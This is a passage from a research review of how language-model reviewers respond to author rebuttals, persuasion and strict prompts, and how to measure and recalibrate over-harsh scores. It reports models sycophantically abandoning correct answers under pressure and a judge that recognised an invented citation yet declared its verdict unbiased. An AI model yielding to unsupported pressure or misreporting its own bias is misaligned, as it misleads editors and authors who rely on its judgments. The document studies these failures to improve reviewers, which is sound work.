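| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | |
| No extra training | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Accept-only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Resist-only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | | | |
| No extra training | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept-only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist-only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Balanced training made both models much better at keeping correct answers, without making them less likely to accept corrections. Resist-only training made them reject most corrections, and it didn't help the larger model keep its correct answers. The results of resist-only training also varied widely between runs, partly because some runs taught the model to refuse to answer.

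The researchers also tried challenging the models without giving a reason, as a paper's author might do to a reviewer. When they expressed doubt about its answer and asked if it was sure, the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. Accuracy stayed at about 73% with balanced training and about 44% with resist-only training, so the resist-only model was stable but wrong more than half the time. In a separate test in which an opponent argued for false claims over several rounds, balanced training reduced the share of claims the model adopted from 61% to 23%.

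The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much this could help an editor. If 80% of disputed criticisms are correct, a reviewer that responded to replies as the untrained 70B model did would be about 24 percentage points less accurate than one that ignored every reply. With balanced training, the reviewer would be only about 2 points less accurate than one that ignored every reply, and it would withdraw most of its false criticisms of sound papers.

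Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model decided whether to change its answer. They could predict about 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the rival one. How confident each message sounded made no significant difference, which is encouraging if assertive authors are a concern. But comparing the plausibility of two answers isn't the same as checking evidence. It works for trivia, where the model has often seen the fact before.

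### Later methods and unseen pressure

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied the same idea to conversations with three rounds of persuasion. They used 1,300 multiple-choice questions on professional and academic knowledge and 946 on safety, and kept half for testing. In each round, a user asserted that a different answer was correct and usually added an appeal, for example to evidence, authority or emotion.

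They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, using two preference pairs for each round. One pair favoured a good conversational reply over the model's original one, and the other favoured the correct answer after that reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers the model had abandoned by the third round, and the percentage of wrong answers it had corrected.

| Training | Knowledge: abandoned | Knowledge: corrected | Safety: abandoned | Safety: corrected |
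|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Resist-only | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Balanced | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

Balanced training removed most of the model's yielding on safety questions and barely changed how often it corrected its mistakes. On knowledge questions, the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its correct answers when challenged. At those rates, it would be more accurate if it ignored every reply, unless at least 45% of the disputed answers were wrong.

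Safety questions may be easier because the safe option is often easy to recognize, regardless of who argues for it. Training also raised the model's accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion, from 72% to 89%, so part of the gain may come from better knowledge of the subject. Reviewing seems more like the knowledge questions, since a valid reply and a bluff can be equally plausible.

In both of these studies, good and bad replies used the same kinds of appeal and differed mainly in whether the answer was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to peer review by comparing pressure with evidence. A user either suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure, or supplied a reference note that supported the right one. The researchers trained four small models with DPO on four sets of questions, with one reply per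 conversation.

Training models only to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often after this training, but it also used evidence to correct its wrong answers about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence improved both skills in only 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3 8B seldom yielded before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four question sets. An editor should therefore check whether a model yields too often before training it to resist pressure.

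Before training, all four models also used the same reference note less often when the user presented it as an opinion. Gemma 3 4B's use of the note fell from 60% to 45%. This tendency could make it harder for authors to get a false criticism withdrawn, because they present their own evidence.

Yielding and using evidence may be hard to separate because they share parts of the model. Ma, Zou and colleagues listed the 50 neurons (small computing units) most involved in yielding on one question set and the 50 most involved in using evidence. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists.

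The conflict can be avoided, though. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and changes how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input as it answers. On one set of questions, the method reduced how often Qwen3.5 9B followed mistaken pressure from 25% to 7%, and increased how often it used valid information from 43% to 54%. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which commercial providers rarely give.

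Authors can also invent kinds of pressure that the training didn't include, and there is little evidence on how well trained models resist these. Tan and colleagues tested their model on new questions but not on new kinds of appeal. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports such a test on five models, after reinforcement learning that rewarded several aspects of a good response separately. The training reduced the models' tendency to adopt an answer suggested in the user's question by 15 to 17 percentage points. It reduced their tendency to give in to a later objection by at most 4 points, although they seem to have seldom given in on that test even before training. An unsupported rebuttal is a later objection, so the larger improvement may not carry over to peer review.

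Training a model both to resist pressure and to accept corrections can also fail to generalise. In *Resist and Update*, a model trained this way did well on familiar cases but showed signs of having memorised the conversation templates.

Two other training methods could suit particular parts of the problem. The first, from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), trains a model to repeat its answer to a plain question when the user adds a preference for a wrong answer. For a reviewer, the two inputs could be a plain and an assertive version of the same paper. This would target framing directly, but it would also preserve any mistake in the review of the plain version. It would be the wrong method for valid rebuttals, which should change the review.

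*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a method for the opposite error, in which a model sticks to its earlier reasoning when new information arrives. The training rewards the model for a correct final answer and for responding much as it would if everything the user had said were in a single message. A reviewer trained this way would treat evidence from a rebuttal much as if it had been in the paper from the start. However, the single message would also include the author's unsupported claims, so the training would need another way to teach the model to discount them.

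### Training that targets judges

The methods above trained models to answer questions. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained models to compare and score other models' answers, which is closer to reviewing. They used about 16,000 examples in three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate judgments that apply stated criteria.
2. DPO teaches it to prefer sound judgments over ones swayed by the order, length or format of the answers, the style of their reasoning or which model they came from.
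3. Reinforcement learning rewards it when its separate scores for two answers agree with its choice between them.

The 8-billion-parameter version of FairJudge agreed with human preferences on 76.8% of items in one test, up from 69.6% before training. Its scores matched its direct comparisons 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%. FairJudge doesn't cover persuasion among its biases, though learning to ignore format and length might make it a little less swayed by presentation. The judge gives its verdict only once, so the tests don't show whether it would stand by that verdict after a reply.

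Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two forms of persuasion, authority and assertive wording. In their method, self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, looks for signs of bias in it and then decides again. This involves no training. They compared self-debiasing with a warning that named the bias in advance, and with feedback from RBD-8B, a model that another team had trained to detect biased judgments.

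The judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. In the authority test, the incorrect answer came with invented citations and scholarly jargon. In the assertive-wording test, the incorrect answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

| Judge and bias | No defense | Warning | Self-debiasing | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
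| **Authority** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| **Assertive wording** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |

RBD-8B was not trained on either of these biases. Its feedback helped judges with authority but not with assertive wording, where two judges did slightly worse after receiving the feedback. The feedback also lowered every judge's accuracy on a third bias absent from its training, a preference for elaborate formatting. Training against some biases therefore does not guarantee protection against others.

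The warnings worked better here than in the experiments described earlier, perhaps because these judges were stronger and each warning named the exact bias being tested. But the persuasive style always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted citations and confident prose would have scored perfectly, even if it would also have rejected correct answers written that way.

When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its mistakes on authority, it often recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, yet still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. This self-criticism corrected 28 of the 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62.

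### From short answers to research papers

A program can check replies to a trivia question against an answer key to decide which to reward, but a paper rarely has one right score. If training rewards scores close to those of human reviewers, the model may mostly learn how harshly they score. The decision to keep or withdraw a single criticism is a better target because the paper often shows whether the criticism is correct.

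Papers are also much longer than the one- or two-sentence messages in Persuasion-Balanced Training, and the evidence that settles a dispute over a paper may be in a supplement dozens of pages away. A reviewer could wrongly keep a criticism because it never found that evidence. More training in resisting pressure wouldn't fix this, and could make the reviewer more confident in its mistake.

Relying on plausibility is also riskier in research than in trivia. A model can check two trivia answers against facts from its training data, but a paper reports new results. A reviewer that keeps whichever claim seems more plausible could reject a correct defense of a surprising finding and accept a conventional excuse for a flawed one.

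Finally, an author's reply may only partly resolve a review's criticisms. It may answer two out of five, or show that a flaw affects only one conclusion. The reviewer should then restore only points deducted for those criticisms, without becoming more generous about the rest.

### What the training data would need

Reviewers should be trained on data where they can't succeed by judging the tone of a reply. One way to do this is to pair the same replies with two versions of a paper that differ in the relevant evidence.

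One example is the objection that the timers in the reading-app trial may have known which pupils had used the app. The paper's supplement explains that the timers worked from anonymous recordings, but researchers have made a second version of the paper without that paragraph or any other mention of the recordings.

| Supplement | Author's reply | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the recordings | Politely cites the supplement | Withdraw the criticism |
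| Describes the recordings | Calls the criticism absurd | Withdraw the criticism |
| Doesn't mention them | Politely cites the supplement | Keep the criticism |
| Doesn't mention them | Calls the criticism absurd | Keep the criticism |

A reviewer gets two of the four cases right if it always keeps the criticism, always withdraws it, or trusts every reply that cites something. Only a reviewer that reads the supplement gets all four right. The second row matters because an author can defend a sound paper badly, and the reviewer should still find the answer.

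Some existing test data would be unsuitable for training a reviewer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests whether models yield to both wrong and right answers, using replies that back the answers with convincing but invented support. That is reasonable for measuring how models respond, but a reviewer rewarded for accepting such support whenever the conclusion was right would learn to accept fabricated evidence.

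Public rebuttals from conferences are more realistic, but the score changes that followed them make poor training targets. At ICLR, the other reviewers' scores were among the strongest predictors of a change, so a model trained on those changes could learn to conform to the other reviewers. Experts would instead have to judge whether each reply answered the criticism.

Training a reviewer to be robust over several turns also requires longer exchanges. In some, the author should repeat an empty objection three or four times, and the reviewer should keep its criticism. In others, the author should begin with bluster and produce the passage that refutes the criticism only in the third reply, and the reviewer should then withdraw it. Without the second kind, the reviewer could learn to ignore everything after the first exchange.

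None of the studies above trained or tested a reviewer model on research papers with matched valid and empty rebuttals. The evidence for balanced training comes from short questions, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A test on papers should use papers and kinds of reply that the training didn't include, and report yielding and stubbornness separately. It should also compare the reviewer's first verdicts on sound papers before and after training, since a model that learns to defend its criticisms may also start to make more of them.

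## How is over-harshness measured, and can it be corrected?

Most of the defenses so far can make a reviewer harsher, whether through a strict instruction, training to hold firm or extra panel members who can veto a paper. A harsh reviewer can score sound papers too low, criticize them falsely or rank them below weaker papers. Simple arithmetic can correct low scores, but it can't remove a false criticism or repair a bad ranking.

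### What to compare a reviewer with

Each kind of harm needs its own measurement and reference.

| Harm | What to measure | Reference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too low | Average difference from the reference scores | Trusted scores for the same papers on the same scale |
| False criticisms | Share of criticisms that are wrong | Error-free papers, or an expert check of each criticism |
| Lost ranking | Rank correlation, or share of pairs in the right order | A trusted order of the papers, on any scale |

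A reviewer model that scores too low hurts authors when the venue uses a fixed cut-off, or when some of the competing papers get a more generous reviewer. If one model scores every paper and the conference accepts the top quarter, taking a point off every score doesn't change which papers are accepted. The decision rule can also be too harsh, for example if it requires a panel of reasonable reviewers to be unanimous.

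Most studies use human scores as the reference. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, measured how noisy these scores are for 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Two human reviewers of the same paper differed by an average of 1.40 points on a ten-point scale. Averaging the three to five reviews of each paper reduces the noise, but the reliability of the average was still only 0.73 for papers on generative models and 0.60 for those on AI's social and ethical effects. Reliability is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from the papers rather than from who reviewed them. The highest correlation a reviewer could expect with such a reference is the square root of its reliability, or about 0.8.

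This noise mostly cancels out over hundreds of papers, so average human ratings are a reasonable reference for severity unless human reviewers as a group are too harsh or too generous. They are a weaker reference for ranking papers, because the noise lowers every model's correlation with them. They can't be used to identify false criticisms, because a rating doesn't show whether a particular objection is right, and an objection that no human raised may still be correct.

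### Reviewer models often start out too generous

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models gave higher scores than the humans did. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest, 1.5 to 2.4 points above the humans depending on the conference, and gave at least 93% of papers an 8 or more. GPT-5.4 scored about half a point below the humans at both ICLR conferences. GPT-5.4 mini scored below them at all three conferences and gave almost no paper an 8.

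Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models overrate weaker papers in particular. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 mini gave 1,441 papers an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from humans. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 got 2.48 points more from the model, while those with a human average of 7.5 got 0.34 points less.

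Zhu and colleagues also report that the model rated 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers as acceptable. That figure exaggerates the problem because their cut-off was 5 on a scale that allowed only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A paper counted as acceptable unless the model gave it a 1 or a 3.

Noise in the human scores also makes any other reviewer look generous to weak papers and harsh to strong ones. Some papers have a low human average partly because they drew severe reviewers, and a fair second opinion would usually be higher. With a reliability of 0.7, papers that humans scored 2.2 points below average would deserve, on average, to be only about 1.5 points below, so a perfectly fair model would appear about 0.7 points too generous. This effect could account for that much of the 2.48 points, and the model's general generosity for another 1.2, leaving some overrating specific to weak papers. Qin and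 colleagues found the same pattern in four models and similarly warn about grouping papers by human score.

A more recent comparison found that two models were harsher than humans only on the best papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, matched by topic. A third were rejected, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were accepted as talks, which the conference reserves for a small number of its strongest papers. The table shows median scores.

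| Conference decision | Human average | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored papers accepted as talks significantly lower than humans did, but their scores for posters and rejected papers did not differ significantly from human scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all three groups higher than humans did. All three models separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but none scored talks significantly higher than posters. None used a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers used both.

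The committee probably chose the talks partly because human reviewers had scored them highly, so a fair second reviewer would tend to score them lower. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez note that these decisions also depend on discussion and available space. Still, the two models give good and excellent papers similar scores, which looks more like compression than general severity. Adding half a point to all their scores would bring the talks' scores closer to the human average but make the models too generous to the rejected papers.

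### Prompts that move the scale

Zhu and colleagues tested how much instructions alone could change GPT-5 mini's scores for the ICLR papers. In their main set-up, they told the model to be critical and gave it one reference paper for each point on the scale, using papers whose human reviewers had all given that score. In one variation, they removed the reference papers. In another, they told the model to act as the most critical member of a top conference's committee and assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. The table shows the distribution of scores under each set-up.

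| Set-up | Scored 3 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| No reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Tough reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

The tough instruction lowered the average score from about 6.8 to 5.8, mostly by turning 8s into 6s. The share of papers scoring 5 or less rose only slightly, from 18% in the main set-up to 20%, so the model became much less likely to praise a paper but not much more likely to reject one.

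The scores also became less informative. Two randomly chosen papers would get the same score about 56% of the time under the tough instruction, compared with 38% with reference papers and 53% without them. Showing the model what each score looks like therefore seems to spread its scores out. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well the tough reviewer's scores agreed with human scores, so the experiment shows that the reviewer became more severe, but not whether the lower scores went to the right papers.

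Qin and colleagues made that comparison by having DeepSeek-V3.2 score all 7,083 papers under ten prompts, five of which are in the table. Bias is the model's average score minus the human average. The average miss is how far the model's scores were from the human scores on average, whether too high or too low.

| Prompt | Bias | Average miss | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review form and rubric only | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
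| Neutral | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Critical | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Area-chair guidance | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Past scores and a deduction | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

The area-chair guidance told the model to be selective and to choose the lower score when undecided. It removed most of the bias and gave the smallest average error, but ranked the papers slightly less well than the neutral prompt did. An editor who looked only at average scores would choose the last prompt, which ranked the papers worst of the ten.

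That prompt gave the model the pattern of past scores and told it to form a preliminary rating, then usually lower it by about one point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. Unlike a spreadsheet subtracting a fixed amount, the model could deduct different amounts from different papers. This may be why its ranking of the papers got worse, though the prompt also differed from the others in several ways.

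The critical prompt did more damage to the separate score for soundness. The rank correlation with human soundness scores fell from 0.348 under the neutral prompt to 0.229, although the average soundness score moved closer to the human one. The model became worse at telling which papers humans considered sound, even though the prompt told it to look for missing evidence and overclaiming. This result comes from one model, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that a strict prompt somewhat improved the overall ranking for two others.

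### Giving the model a score to aim for

An editor could also give the model a target score, known as an anchor, before it writes the review. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested this on 98 health research outputs that a university was assessing internally against the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. Two to four specialists had scored each output from 1 to 4 and written reports. Three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 405B and Falcon3 10B) reviewed each output, once without guidance and once with the specialists' rounded average score.

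The anchor made the models' scores more accurate in all seven combinations of model and prompt. Llama 3.1 405B matched the specialists' score 64% of the time without the anchor and 84% with it, and its average error fell from 0.37 to 0.16 points. The smallest gain was for one of the Llama 3.1 8B prompts, from 49% to 55%.

When Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, the final score matched the supplied one only 32% of the time, so the models weren't simply copying it. In the set-up the researchers analysed most closely, supplying the correct score fixed 31 of the 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of the 82 that had been too high.

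The written reasons changed along with the score. When an anchor raised the score, the review contained more sentences about strengths and fewer about weaknesses. When an anchor lowered it, the review mentioned novelty and world-leading work less often and weak methods slightly more often. The research outputs were the same, so the model was adjusting its reasons to fit the score.

The new reasons often differed from the specialists'. Another language model checked how many of the specialists' points each review covered, counting partial coverage as half. When the models had originally overrated an output, their reviews covered 24% of the specialists' criticisms if the anchor had corrected the score and 20% if it hadn't. When they had underrated an output, their reviews covered more than three quarters of the specialists' praise. An author could therefore receive the right low score with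 criticisms that no specialist had made. The study didn't check whether those criticisms were valid, so they may be.

The experiment shows the effect of a correct anchor, but an editor who already had the specialists' score would hardly need the model's. In practice the anchor would have to be a prediction, and a wrong one could mislead the reviewer. An anchor also changes the model's verdict without adding evidence about the paper, much as persuasion does. The three models are old, and stronger ones may respond differently. An editor who only wants scores at the right level can more safely let the model finish the review and adjust the score afterwards.

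### Correcting the score afterwards

Adjusting scores after the fact so that their average matches a reference is called recalibration. To see how much it can help, let dᵢ be the model's score for paper i minus the reference score, and let b be the average of these differences, which is the bias. Then

average of dᵢ² = b² + average of (dᵢ − b)².

This follows from writing each difference as b + (dᵢ − b) and squaring it. The cross term, 2b(dᵢ − b), averages to zero because deviations from an average cancel out, so the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Subtracting b from every score removes the squared bias and leaves the variance unchanged.

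Suppose a reviewer scores three papers 1, 2 and 3 points too low. The average squared error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.67. The bias, or average error, is −2, and its square accounts for 4 of that 4.67. If an editor adds two points to every score, the errors become +1, 0 and −1, and the average squared error falls to about 0.67.

The same calculation works on the essay scores from Song and colleagues, who compared single judges with a debate between a strict judge and a lenient one. The table gives the root-mean-square error before and after recalibration.

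| Arrangement | Error | Bias | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | −0.753 | about 0.62 |
| Single neutral judge | 0.644 | −0.141 | about 0.63 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | +0.086 | about 0.58 |
| Strict–lenient debate | 0.935 | −0.586 | about 0.73 |

Before recalibration, the strict judge's error was much larger than the neutral judge's. Afterwards, the two were practically equal, so nearly all of the strict judge's extra error came from severity. Its ranking of the essays was also not significantly worse. Recalibration therefore removed most of the harm the strict instruction did to these scores, but the instruction had no visible benefit. On the news summaries that Song and colleagues also tested, the errors after recalibration were about 0.64 for the strict judge, 0.59 for the neutral judge and 0.67 for the debate.

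These results are only rough, because the errors and biases are averages over six models with very different biases, and the formula strictly applies to one model at a time. Song and colleagues give enough detail about the essay debates to calculate the remaining error separately for five of the six models, and it is between 0.5 and 0.6 for each. The pooled figure of 0.73 is therefore probably too high, and much of the debate's error may be correctable. The debate also ranked the essays less well than the neutral judge did, which is better evidence against it.

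The lenient judge has the smallest error in the table, but it ranked the essays slightly less well than the neutral judge (a correlation of 0.478 versus 0.504). Human scores for the essays were fairly high, so a judge that gives mostly high scores will have a smaller error even if it is worse at telling good essays from bad ones. Song and colleagues make the same point.

The calculation is cleaner with the figures from Qin and colleagues, which cover one model and real papers. The neutral prompt's root-mean-square error is about 1.74 points, and recalibration would reduce it to 1.13. With the area-chair guidance, the error would fall only from 1.17 to 1.15, because that prompt had already removed most of the bias. The prompt with the deduction would stay at 1.18. After recalibration, the error across all ten prompts would range from 1.13 to 1.18, and the neutral prompt has both the smallest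 remaining error and the best rank correlation. These differences are small, and they are measured on the same papers that would be used to fit the correction. Still, they suggest it is better to ask for a neutral review and correct the score afterwards than to ask for a harsher review.

The editor needs some papers with trusted scores to estimate the bias. If the remaining error is 1.13 points, an estimate from n papers has a standard error of 1.13/√n, or about 0.11 points for 100 papers. The correction applies only to the model and prompt that produced the scores. GPT-5 mini gave an 8 to half the ICLR 2023 papers in the main set-up of Zhu and colleagues, but an 8 or more to only about a fifth of those in the benchmark by Li, Xiong and colleagues. The two studies used different samples and different prompts, and an editor who used one study's correction with the other's prompt could easily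 make the scores worse.

A single correction can also leave whole fields with scores that are too low. Qin and colleagues adjusted four models' scores to match the average and spread of the human scores. All four models still scored papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points below the human average, and scored papers on AI's social and ethical effects above it. The editor could estimate a separate bias for each field, but would need enough trusted scores in each one.

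### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration changes a review's score but not its text. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested reviewers on error-free papers, roughly a fifth of one reviewer's criticisms were clearly false. Adding a point to that reviewer's scores would not remove those criticisms, so an area chair might still reject a paper because of one, and the paper's authors would still have to answer it. The editor can reduce this harm only by checking the criticisms.

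Correction is also limited when a reviewer gives many papers the same score. If a model gives both a good paper and an excellent one a 6, any formula that uses only the score will give them the same new score. The tough reviewer in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues gave 73% of papers a 6, so no such formula can separate those papers.

An editor can stretch compressed scores until they vary as much as human scores do. The stretched scores look more decisive, but they contain no new information about the papers and may be less accurate. Suppose the stretched and human scores have the same average and variance σ², and correlate at r. The average squared difference between them is then 2σ²(1 − r). At r = 0.4, this is 1.2σ², which is worse than the σ² the editor would get by giving every paper the average human score.

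Stretching also magnifies the effect of presentation. If assertive writing adds 0.4 points and the editor stretches the scores by a factor of 1.5, the same writing adds 0.6. Raising every score by the same amount does not reduce the effect either. Adding back the 1.36 points that Li, Wang and colleagues' strict prompt took off would leave the 0.72-point gap between favourable and unfavourable framing of the evidence.

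Features that have no obvious bearing on quality can also distort recalibrated scores. Qin and colleagues split papers into thirds by title length and compared the longest third with the shortest, adjusting for other features of the paper and for the human score that its text would predict. Relative to human scores, the four models' scores were 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for the papers with long titles. This doesn't prove that a longer title raises a score, because title length may correlate with something else that models and humans judge differently. But adjusting the models' scores to match the overall human average would not remove the difference.

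Recalibration can even make persuasion more harmful to authors who don't use it. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. If half of all authors rewrote their papers and gained that much, the average score would rise by about 0.22 points, and an editor who recalibrated to the old average would subtract 0.22 from every score. The rewritten papers would keep about half of their gain, while the unchanged papers would score 0.22 points lower than before.
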